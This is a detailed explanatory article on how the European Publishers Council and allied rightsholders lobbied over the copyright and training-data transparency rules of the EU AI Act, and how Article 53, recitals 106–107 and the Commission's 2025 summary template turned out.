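# The European Publishers Council and the copyright rules of the EU AI Act: the 2023 negotiations and their result

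## The European Publishers Council and the law under negotiation

The European Publishers Council (EPC) is a lobby group in Brussels whose members are the chairmen and chief executives of large European media companies. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In 2023, while the EU institutions negotiated its final text, the EPC and a changing set of allies pressed for rules requiring AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used to train their models and to get permission for using them. Part of what they wanted is now law in Article 53 of the Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content.

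### A group of chief executives

Twelve chief executives and owners of publishing houses founded the EPC in 1991, according to News Media Coalition's undated profile, *European Publishers Council*. The profile gives the membership as 25 and lists Christian Van Thillo, head of the Belgian group now called DPG Media, as chairman. *Global Publishing Groups Call for Legal Framework for AI Applications in News* (Cross-Kovoor, 2023) lists Axel Springer, News UK, The Guardian, DMG Media and Condé Nast among the members. The European Publishers Council lists television, radio, digital marketplaces, e-learning and databases among its members' businesses, as well as news, journals and books.

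The European Publishers Council (EPC) has also insisted that it is "not a trade association", which is the main difference between it and the other publishers' bodies in Brussels. The European Newspaper Publishers' Association (ENPA) represents 16 national associations in 13 countries, and the Federation of European Publishers (FEP) represents 29 national associations of book and journal publishers. The European Magazine Media Association (EMMA) claims to represent 15,000 publishing houses, and News Media Europe more than 2,400 news brands as of early 2024. Those bodies represent small publishers as well as large ones, while the EPC represents about two dozen big groups, whose heads can presumably agree on a position faster than 29 national associations can.

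The EPC is a small operation by the standards of Brussels lobbying. LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)*, which republishes data from the EU Transparency Register, gives lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time lobbyists for 2019, well before the AI Act talks. LobbyFacts warns that the EPC may have over-declared. For comparison, LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe* (2024) gives €300,000 to €399,999 and three full-time lobbyists for 2023, so the two groups were probably about the same size.

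### The path of the law

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each adopt a position, and the three institutions negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The dates below for the AI Act, up to the December 2023 deal, come from *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024).

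- 21 April 2021: the Commission presents its proposal.
- December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The trilogues open at nine the same evening, a haste that Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* put down to the European elections due the next year.
- 24 October 2023: the negotiators hold what Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) called a key trilogue meeting.
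- 8–9 December 2023: Parliament and Council reach a political agreement.
- 2 February 2024: the member states' ambassadors, meeting in a committee known as COREPER, approve the text.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament votes for the final text.

### How copyright got into the Act

The 2021 draft regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as broad real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and required precautions for others, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Because these rules depended on how AI was used, they applied whether or not a developer had permission to copy its training data.

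OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, days before the Council adopted its position. People could use it for almost anything, so it fitted none of the draft's categories. It had also learned to write from other people's text, including the work of professional writers. In *World IP Day 2023* (2023), News Media Europe recalled that its staff had been amazed by the tool and then "slightly troubled", because its training data evidently included journalism, some of it from behind paywalls. The association also worried that fewer people would click through to newspapers if search engines answered their questions with ready-made summaries.

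The Council's text already mentioned general-purpose AI, but mainly so that the Commission could later extend some of the requirements for high-risk systems to it. Parliament was still drafting, so the creative industries turned to it. On 19 April 2023, 42 German associations and trade unions representing more than 140,000 authors and performers urged the EU institutions to toughen the draft and named ChatGPT as a threat to their copyright, as reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023). Members of Parliament were by then working on rules for "foundation models", their term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. (The final Act calls roughly the same thing general-purpose AI models.) For generative models, they added a duty to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.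 Creative Commons' *EU Adopts Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes these additions as a direct response to ChatGPT's explosive adoption.

The copyright clause was drafted quickly and showed signs of haste. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal commentary written that spring on a leaked draft, criticised the lack of any assessment of what the new duty would mean in practice. The timing also shaped the publishers' later efforts. When the trilogues opened, only Parliament's version contained the clause, so its supporters had to keep it in the text before they could try to strengthen it.

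### Text and data mining, and the opt-out

EU copyright law already had a rule that seemed to cover AI training, and much of the argument in 2023 was about how to make it work.

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as the use of any automated technique to analyse digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns or trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for mining in the course of scientific research. Article 4 extends this permission to everyone, including companies, provided they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. This reservation, known as the opt-out, can be machine-readable for material on the open web, for instance in a site's metadata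 or its terms and conditions.

For example, a newspaper might put its articles online free of charge, and an AI developer might use a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) to copy the whole archive into its training data. If the newspaper has not reserved its rights, and if training counts as mining, Article 4 covers the copying, and the developer owes no fee and does not need permission. If the newspaper has reserved its rights, the exception does not apply and the developer needs a licence. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Act* also summarises the position of model providers under the final Act this way. A university mining the same archive for research could disregard the reservation. If the crawler had bypassed a paywall, the exception would not apply even without a reservation, because the developer had no lawful access.

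In 2023 News Media Europe doubted that training a generative model counted as text and data mining, because ChatGPT produces new text and nobody had such a tool in mind when negotiating the directive. The Wolters Kluwer commentary treated the definition as broad enough for much of AI training. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to settle the point, but in November 2026 one of its advocates general, who advise the judges without binding them, treated copying for training as falling within the exception (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considered the question hypothetical in the case before him, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, and warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional. If the Court follows him, the opt-out becomes publishers' main means of keeping their open websites out of developers' training data.

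A newspaper that has opted out has little way to check whether the developer complied. Its server logs may record a crawler's visit, but they don't show what the developer kept. The developer may also have taken the articles from a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, without ever visiting the newspaper's site. The model's answers provide little evidence either, since models rarely reproduce a training text outright, according to the Wolters Kluwer commentary. Only the developer knows what went into the training data, and if it keeps that secret, the newspaper cannot detect a breach of its right, let alone prove one in court.

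The opt-out worked better where the data were public. Artists could search the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion on the website HaveIBeenTrained, and by late April 2023 the company running the site reported that more than a billion artworks had been removed from the training set. Text publishers had nothing comparable for ChatGPT. In October 2023 the European Federation of Journalists, EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe told the AI Act's negotiators, in a letter the EPC did not sign, that without transparency rightsholders cannot check whether developers have respected an opt-out (*Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation*, 2023).

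The opt-out had weaknesses that transparency would not have fixed. News Media Europe admitted in April 2023 that press publishers had been reluctant to use it because they had found that it made them less visible in search engines. Some developers later offered their own opt-out controls based on robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* points out that each control covers only that company's own models, and that of the companies that responded, only Google explicitly presented its version as a way to comply with Article 4. In October 2026, Creative Commons still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard for opting out and no respect for existing tools such as robots.txt.

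### What the EPC signed

Between July 2023 and March 2024, the EPC signed at least six public texts on AI and copyright, all of them joint. The signatory counts in the table include the EPC.

| Date | Form | Signatories | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | Joint statement | 12 organisations, among them EMMA, ENPA, FEP and IFPI (record companies) | The EU institutions in the trilogues |
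| 9 August 2023 | Open letter | 10 organisations, among them Agence France-Presse, The Associated Press, Getty Images and The Authors Guild | Policymakers and industry leaders worldwide |
| 6 September 2023 | Global Principles for AI | 26 organisations, among them EMMA, ENPA, News Media Europe and publishers' associations from Japan to Argentina | AI developers and regulators worldwide |
| 19 October 2023 | Letter, with the Global Principles attached | 3: EPC, Digital Content Next and News/Media Alliance | The G7 governments and the EU |
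| 1 February 2024 | Joint statement | "Over two hundred" by the coalition's own count | EU member states, the day before their ambassadors voted |
| 13 March 2024 | Joint statement | 21 European and international organisations | The European Parliament |

The text most closely tied to the AI Act is the July statement, which IFPI, the record companies' federation, published as *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023). In it, the coalition asked for detailed records of the works used in training and for those works to be used only with prior permission.

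The August open letter, *Preserving public trust in media through unified AI regulation and practices* (2023), had a wider audience and a different set of authors, half of them news agencies, photo agencies and American publishers' bodies. They wanted transparency about all training sets, rightsholders' consent for training and for outputs, clear labels on AI-generated content, and steps by providers to eliminate bias and misinformation. They also wanted media companies to be free to negotiate collectively with AI developers. Malik, reporting for Reuters, led with that last demand, which the July coalition had not raised. Unlike the others, it is more a matter for competition law than for a law on AI systems.

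News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is the longest of the six texts. It sets out twelve principles, on subjects ranging from intellectual property to privacy and sustainable development, and lists five organisations that joined after publication, bringing the total to 31. Several of the principles go beyond the July statement. Under these principles, a company with permission to crawl a publisher's site for a search index must ask again before using its articles in a language model. Developers must disclose when a commercial system runs on a dataset assembled by a non-profit or research body. Companies that deploy AI to provide information should be responsible for its output, with no legal safe harbour. Large platforms must not discriminate against publishers based on how those publishers choose to let others use their content, which addresses publishers'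 fear of vanishing from search results.

On transparency, though, the Principles repeat the July statement almost word for word, including the sentence under which missing records "give rise to a presumption of use". Only four organisations signed both texts: the EPC, EMMA, ENPA and STM, the association of academic publishers. One or more of them probably reused the wording of the Brussels statement. The European Publishers Council's *Publishing and Journalism Organisations Unite to Release Comprehensive Global Principles for AI* (2023) also linked the release to the negotiations on the AI Act, which it described in its opening as intensifying. Six weeks later the EPC and two American associations sent the Principles to the G7 governments, which were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The copy that the News/Media Alliance (2023) published went to the White House science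 office.

In both of its 2024 statements, issued after the December deal, the coalition backed the agreed text as a minimum or first step. The European Publishers Council's *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders on the AI Act* (2024) puts the number of organisations behind the February text at more than two hundred, but CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) lists 106 signatories, with the EPC sixth. In the March statement, in CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), the coalition thanked Parliament on the day of its vote and asked to help draft the template for the training-content summary.

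No statement on the AI Act by the EPC alone has been found from between April and December 2023. The EPC's archive of posts on copyright has nothing between May 2021 and July 2023, and its two entries for 2023 are both coalition texts. The archive is incomplete, though. It lacks the August letter, so it may also lack a statement by the EPC alone. The closest to a separate statement is a quotation from the EPC's executive director, Angela Mills Wade, in the September press release. She invited regulators to set up legal frameworks that would encourage innovation while AI developed responsibly and with full respect for publishers' intellectual property. Much of her sentence comes directly from the July statement.

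Other groups issued statements of their own. The Federation of European Publishers welcomed Parliament's June vote in *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, and joined writers and booksellers in a further appeal at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October. The EPC's 2023 record consists of positions it shared with record companies, film producers, photo agencies and American newspapers, so it doesn't show which demands the EPC's own members cared about most. By March 2025 the EPC was willing to act alone, and it objected in its own name to the draft code of practice under the Act in *EPC submits its response to the Third Draft* (2025).

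## Disclosure of training content: full records or a public summary

People who called for transparency about training data in 2023 could mean any of three documents:

- a record of works, in which the developer lists each article, photograph or song it used, so that a newspaper can look for its own;
- a public summary, which describes the training content in general terms, for instance by naming the largest datasets;
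- technical documentation, a file on how the developer built the model and what data it used, which regulators can request and rightsholders cannot.

The EPC and its allies asked for full records of training content, but under the final Act they get a public summary. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

### The argument of July 2023

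The joint statement that IFPI published starts from the premise that developers should train only on works they have accessed lawfully. If a developer breaks that rule, the rightsholder must be able to enforce its rights, and it can't do so without knowing that the developer used its work. The coalition drew four conclusions:

1. Developers should keep detailed records of the protected works they use and of the basis on which they accessed them.
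2. The records should go back to the start of development, to provide "a full chain of use".
3. Developers should make this information available to rightsholders.
4. If a developer fails to keep detailed records, the law should presume that it used "the data in question".

Keeping records from the start of data collection matters because copyright restricts copying, and most of the copying happens at that stage. A record of only the final, filtered dataset would leave out anything the developer copied and later discarded.

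A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant copied its work. This gives developers a reason not to keep careful records, which could be used as evidence against them. The presumption of use removes the advantage of having no records. The newspaper would still not win automatically, because the use might have been lawful, for instance if the newspaper had never opted out of text and data mining.

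The coalition didn't specify whether a developer could rebut the presumption, or which data are "in question" when there is no record to consult (presumably whatever the claimant names). Read literally, the presumption applies only to developers that fail to keep records, so one that kept perfect records but refused to show them would escape it.

Enforcing copyright may not require full records either. A newspaper needs to know whether its own articles were used, and a search tool or a duty to answer requests might be enough for that. But the coalition's demand leaves room for such solutions, because it asked for access for rightsholders rather than publication.

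### Parliament's clause and two readings of it

Parliament had adopted a weaker duty a month earlier. Article 28b(4)(c) of its text required providers of generative models to document, and publish, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of how they had used copyrighted material in training. The coalition described this as a duty "to record the data used to train AI", including copyrighted material, and to make it available in enough detail for rightsholders to identify and enforce their rights.

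That description leaves out the word "summary". It also adds a record of the data themselves, coverage of data not protected by copyright, and a purpose against which to judge the level of detail. Parliament's sentence does use the verb "document", which gives the coalition some support, but it requires documenting the summary. Perhaps the coalition was describing the clause it hoped for.

The journalists' federation, EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe were more sceptical in their October letter, *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation*, which the EPC did not sign. They called Parliament's wording unclear and difficult to implement, and warned that a simple summary would not show rightsholders whether a developer was exploiting their content. They wanted AI systems to "automatically record" everything fed into them "for training, input or any other purpose".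 "Input" would cover articles that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, after training has ended. The letter contains no presumption of use.

EMMA and ENPA signed both texts, so the difference probably reflects tactics more than disagreement among publishers. They backed the clause in July as a first step, and by October they wanted to rewrite it.

### Volume, copyright status and trade secrets

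COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, supported disclosure but thought that listing every item would be unworkable because of the "unfathomable quantity" of training data. It also argued that such a list would not help anyone check whether a developer had respected opt-outs and accessed works lawfully. It proposed that developers instead list the websites and other sources they had used and the opt-out signals they had honoured.

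The October letter responded to the objection about volume by saying that software can do the recording. This seems right for new crawls, because a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it and can easily keep that address. Recording is harder for old collections whose compilers kept poor records, and an address doesn't show who owns the text on the page.

COMMUNIA's other point holds for a newspaper that opted out its whole site before any crawling began, but not for one that opted out partway through or whose articles were copied to other people's sites. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), from a task force of France's advisory council on copyright, called for more detail, including domain names and even dated URLs, which give the address of each page and the day it was collected.

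Limiting disclosure to copyrighted data caused a separate problem, because copyright arises without registration and developers have no register in which to check billions of web pages. Paul Keller, in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, called it unworkable to separate protected from public-domain material and apply different standards to each. Recording everything, as the October letter proposed, removes the need to sort but makes the record longer.

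Developers also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. The American company xAI made this argument against a similar Californian law that took effect in January 2026. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), a federal court rejected the challenge in March and xAI is appealing. A full record of works would also identify potential claimants, and Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to be opaque.

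Bensamoun and colleagues replied that a developer can publish its list of ingredients (the works and sources) and keep the recipe (how it filters and processes them) secret. They conceded that if the filtering stays secret, a summary may include works that the developer later removed. The developer would then have the chance to prove that it had complied with the law.

### Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107

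The negotiators kept Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" but changed much of the text around it. Article 53(1)(d) is a single sentence, and most of the guidance on its meaning is in recital 107. This recital is part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the article but cannot create duties.

The summary must be about "the content used for training". Parliament's version covered only copyrighted data, but the Spanish presidency of the Council removed that limit in a redraft. This was a gain for the publishers, because a provider can't leave something out on the grounds that its copyright status is unclear.

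Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, it could list the main data collections and give "a narrative explanation" of the other sources. It must also take due account of trade secrets.

Under the recital, the summary is also meant to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights. That phrase is missing from the passage of the December 2023 draft that the Kluwer Copyright Blog quoted, which also had "comprehensive" instead of the later "generally comprehensive". The final Act therefore includes two of the things the coalition had read into Parliament's clause, the wider coverage and the enforcement purpose, but not the record of works.

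The provider must write the summary according to "a template provided by the AI Office", so the legislators left the argument over how detailed it must be for later. Keller was content with this, as he expected high-level descriptions to be enough for outsiders to check whether a provider had used lawfully accessible sources.

In the joint statement of March 2024, the coalition welcomed a summary of "the works used for training", but the Act uses the word "content". A work is a single article or song, so a summary of works suggests something close to a catalogue, whereas a provider can describe content dataset by dataset.

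### The Commission's template

The Commission settled the level of detail on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different requirements for different sources:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets compiled by others | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content; a general description of the rest |
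| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it crawled itself | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, types of site, and the top 10% of domains |
| User data | Which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

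The provider ranks the domains it crawled by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list gives only domain names, such as "example.com", without pages or quantities. It leaves out content the provider obtained through Common Crawl, which belongs under public datasets. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% threshold soon after publication.

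The provider must also give the size of its training data, but only by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the middle box covers one billion to ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), a ten-thousandfold range. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed precise figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had watered down much of the detail.

The Commission explained that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires. It recommended, but did not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they had scraped a domain that the summary does not list. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the provider used a particular work. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The mandatory part of the summary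 does not cover articles that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model is trained on them.

### An invented newspaper

The following example uses invented numbers. A regional newspaper has 400,000 articles online and opted out of text and data mining on 1 January 2024. A large developer crawled two million domains between March 2022 and June 2025, and the newspaper's site ranks 150,000th among them by amount of content. The crawl supplied 120,000 of the paper's articles for training, including 20,000 published after the opt-out. Another 90,000 came from Common Crawl and 5,000 from a data broker.

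| Rule | What the newspaper could learn |
|---|---|
| The coalition's demand, July 2023 | All 215,000 articles, with the claimed basis for each. If the developer kept no records, a court would presume use |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Whatever counts as "sufficiently detailed": perhaps a list of news sites, perhaps only "news articles from the web" |
| Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107, without a template | That the developer used Common Crawl and also crawled news sites |
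| The 2025 template | That its site is among 200,000 listed domains, which crawler visited, and that crawling ran from March 2022 to June 2025 |

The newspaper could use the coalition's record to identify 20,000 articles that the mining exception cannot cover. From the template, it learns only that the developer kept crawling for 18 months after the opt-out, not whether it crawled the newspaper's site. The newspaper could write to the developer about its suspicions, but it would hardly have enough for a lawsuit. It also learns nothing specific about the broker's 5,000 articles. It could look for the other 90,000 in Common Crawl's public index if the summary names the edition the developer used.

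If the newspaper ranked 250,000th, it would drop off the list and depend on the developer to answer voluntarily. If the developer were a small company, the list would end at 1,000 domains. A mid-sized newspaper can easily fall below such a cutoff. The EPC's members have large sites, so they are more likely to appear on the list.

### Rejection, and the first summaries

Six days after the template appeared, 40 organisations rejected it, along with the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, in the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The signatories included the EPC and all four groups behind the October 2023 letter. They called it "simply untrue" that the template would provide sufficient transparency about most of the copyrighted works used in training. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and Parliament and the member states to challenge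 how it had come about.

The statement doesn't identify any field of the template that should change. When it quotes the Act's enforcement purpose, it names only holders of copyright and related rights as beneficiaries, whereas recital 107 refers to "parties with legitimate interests". The European Commission had also counted researchers, consumers and people whose personal data were used among those parties.

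Providers were slow to publish summaries. The duty applied immediately to models released from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year, and older models have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model. The worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing that followed the template.

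Enforcement changed that, and by late 2026 *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, included 80 summaries, with some from all six of those companies. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. Every OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta summary it had graded got a D+ for usefulness, while the small French developer Pleias got an A+. The lab treats optional fields as mandatory, so a poor grade doesn't prove a breach of the Act.

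AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most providers mentioned datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version. The invented newspaper would therefore have been unable to find its name on a domain list or look up its articles in Common Crawl.

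The Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time that month, asking leading developers for information on copyright compliance and other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The presumption returns

On 10 March 2026, before most of these summaries existed, the European Parliament revived the coalition's 2023 demands in a non-binding resolution. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". It suggests that the EU's intellectual property office could notify rightsholders when a developer has used their work. Parliament also argues that merely naming the third-party content used does not disclose a trade secret.

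Parliament also asked the Commission to propose a presumption of use, and its version is more precise than the coalition's. The presumption would apply when a provider fails to comply fully with its transparency obligations, so it would include a developer that keeps records but withholds them. A developer could rebut it by proving that it did not use the work. The presumption would cover articles a chatbot retrieves as well as training data, and a provider that loses in court would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. In practice, developers would need something like the coalition's full records, since it is hard to prove that an article was absent from a dataset without knowing what was in it.

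The itemised list, however, covers only copyrighted content, so developers would again have to sort protected from unprotected material. The negotiators had removed this problem from Parliament's text in 2023.

The European Commission replied within months in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It responded to the requests on the template, the Code of Practice and the presumption of use under a single heading, but did not mention the presumption. It described the template, repeated its recommendation that providers answer rightsholders voluntarily, and promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. Elsewhere in the reply, it undertook to investigate measures to strengthen their "enforcement position". A presumption of use could be one such measure, but the Commission did not indicate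 that it was considering one.

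## Permission, opt-outs and training outside Europe

Good records would show a newspaper that a developer used its articles, but whether the developer was allowed to use them depends on which of two kinds of rule applies. Under a permission-first (opt-in) rule, a developer needs a licence before it copies anything. Under an opt-out rule, it may copy whatever it can lawfully access until the publisher objects. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive is an opt-out rule for text and data mining.

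The choice matters most for publishers that object late or never. The invented newspaper opted out in January 2024. Under an opt-out rule, the developer owes nothing for the articles it copied from the paper's open website in 2022 and 2023, whereas it would have needed a licence for all of them under a permission-first rule.

### "Appropriate prior authorisations"

In the July 2023 statement that IFPI published, the EPC and its allies called it essential that developers train on content "accessed lawfully, including by appropriate prior authorisations". This seems to require permission before training, but the words "including" and "appropriate" make that unclear. The coalition may have meant that a licence is one way to get lawful access, or that it is the only way. It did not mention text and data mining or the opt-out.

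The table compares the stricter reading with existing law, assuming that training counts as mining.

| The article | Existing law | Permission first |
|---|---|---|
| On the open web, no opt-out | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| On the open web, opted out | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Behind a paywall that the crawler bypassed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The demand adds something only for articles on the open web whose publisher has not opted out. For those articles, it is hard to reconcile with the same statement's call for AI systems to comply with "the existing EU copyright framework", which includes the mining exception. The two are consistent only if training was never text and data mining. In that case, developers already needed a licence for everything, and the coalition was asking for enforcement rather than a new right. Perhaps the wording was vague so that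 twelve organisations could sign it without agreeing on the exception.

News Media Europe, which did not sign the July statement, was more direct. In its *Copyright recommendations* of April 2024, it asked for a "corrective review" of Article 4(3) so that mining press publications would require the publisher's opt-in. This request to change the law at least allows that current law may not require permission.

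Developers' main objection to requiring permission first is the number of licences they would need. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that an opt-out spares developers from licensing "every single piece of content" while leaving rightsholders in control of their work. Biga concedes that this depends on clear criteria for a valid opt-out and on standardised, machine-readable ways to express one.

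An opt-out can still support a market in licences, because a publisher that has reserved its rights can sell permission to use its work. But developers have little reason to pay if they can ignore the reservation undetected. The EPC's Angela Mills Wade made a similar point in June 2025, when she said that weak rules and vague transparency requirements could undermine licensing (Preiss, 2025, *Publishers warn EU AI rules may hurt licensing market*). At the same event, OpenAI's Jakob Kucharczyk pointed to his company's growing number of partnerships with news publishers.

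### The copyright policy, phrase by phrase

Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy. The phrases below come from the December 2023 draft that Paul Keller quoted on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The final text differs slightly. For example, it uses "comply with" where the draft had "respect".

- **"put in place a policy"**: The duty is to have a policy, and the AI Office supervises it. A newspaper that wants compensation for unlawful copying still has to sue under copyright law.
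- **"to respect Union copyright law"**: Keller observed that this doesn't require much on its face, because companies operating in the EU must obey its copyright law anyway.
- **"in particular to identify and respect"**: The developer has to look for opt-outs, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it never noticed one.
- **"including through state of the art technologies where applicable"**: A developer presumably can't rely on an outdated tool if a better one can detect more opt-outs.
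- **"the reservations of rights expressed pursuant to Article 4(3)"**: These are the opt-outs from the mining exception. The clause contains no general duty to obtain licences.

The accompanying recitals are closer to the coalition's language. They state that any use of protected content "requires the authorization of the rightholder concerned unless relevant copyright exceptions apply". Those exceptions include the mining exception, which removes much of the requirement.

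The clause was also closer to what COMMUNIA had proposed than to the July statement, and the association welcomed it.

### The price of citing Article 4(3)

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers to honour publishers' opt-outs, but it also weakened the publishers' case that developers should need permission first. Keller considered this second effect the more interesting one. Before the Act, some, including News Media Europe, had doubted that the exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive covered generative AI, because lawmakers didn't have it in mind when they wrote the directive. Keller replied that even if they didn't, the lawmakers who adopted the AI Act plainly recognised that Article 4 applies to training, since they told model developers to respect opt-outs from it.

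The Hungarian publisher Like Company has since taken the contrary view in court. According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, the company contends that training falls outside the exception, and that wider use without consent would undermine the economic protection the directive gives press publishers. The argument has some merit, because a chatbot trained on a newspaper's archive might compete with the newspaper in a way that a researcher mining the archive for trends does not.

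Keller's argument is probably the stronger one, though it isn't conclusive either. It would be odd for lawmakers to write a duty specifically for model developers around an exception that doesn't apply to them. But the recital requires permission from providers "if they want to carry out text and data mining" over reserved works, which leaves open whether everything a developer does in training is mining. The AI Act also did not amend the Copyright Directive.

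A newspaper that complains about an ignored opt-out implies that the developer could have used its articles if the newspaper had not opted out. Its lawyers can argue first that the developer needed permission and keep the opt-out as a fallback, but it is harder to lobby for both at once. Even the European Parliament, which revived the demand for itemised records in March 2026, framed its position in terms of opting out. According to the Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*, its position is that rightsholders should be able to exclude their work from training, and that the EU's intellectual property office could manage a list of opt-outs.

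### "AI laundering"

These measures would do little for European publishers if developers could avoid them by training elsewhere. The July coalition used the term "AI laundering" for copying works in a country with looser rules and then selling the finished model in Europe. To prevent this, the coalition wanted the record-keeping duty to cover all systems that developers make available in the EU or "that produce output used in the EU", wherever they were trained. The output condition would cover, for example, an American company that uses a model never sold in Europe to write articles for a European website.

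Recital 106 adopts part of the coalition's territorial demand. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The recital does not mention output. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the passage refers explicitly to the copyright policy, whereas the coalition's territorial demand concerned records.

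The reason given in the recital is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". Suppose a French developer honours every opt-out and pays for the articles it still wants. An American rival that trained on everything for free could otherwise sell a better or cheaper model in France. The recital is meant to protect the French company, but publishers also benefit.

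Copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where someone makes a copy decides whether the copy is lawful. COMMUNIA understood why lawmakers wanted every model sold in the EU to meet the same product requirements. But these requirements concern copyright compliance before the model reaches the EU, and COMMUNIA could not see how, without an international agreement, EU copyright law would apply to scraping and training abroad.

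In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), a paper for the Lisbon Council think tank, João Pedro Quintais examined whether the Act improperly extends its reach beyond Europe. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he thinks recital 106 creates more confusion than clarity. Training abroad falls under local copyright rules even if the developer later releases the model in Europe. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) adds the formal problem that the extraterritorial reach appears only in the recital, not in Article 53.

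The best defence of the recital is that it regulates sales rather than copying. The EU can set safety standards for toys sold in its shops without governing the factories that make them, and it could likewise bar a model whose developer ignored opt-outs. But the article requires a policy to comply with *Union copyright law*. If that law doesn't reach copying in Virginia, a developer can argue that its policy needn't cover it either, and a recital can't add a duty that isn't in the article. Keller called the passage a necessary intervention, but he too wondered whether it was legally feasible.

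### An American model and a German archive

Suppose a German newspaper has put a valid opt-out on its entire website. An American developer copies the archive to servers in Virginia, trains a model there and sells access to it in Germany.

In Quintais's view, American law decides whether the copying was lawful, and the German opt-out has no legal effect on it. The newspaper can't win damages in Germany for the training, but it could sue there if the model reproduced its articles for German users, because that use takes place in Germany.

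If the recital is effective, the developer needs a policy for honouring the opt-out even though it trained in Virginia. The AI Office could fine it for having none, and that threat might be enough to make it respect German opt-outs everywhere. The recital would still give the newspaper no claim for payment, so the coalition would have closed the loophole only for enforcement by regulators, not for lawsuits by its own members.

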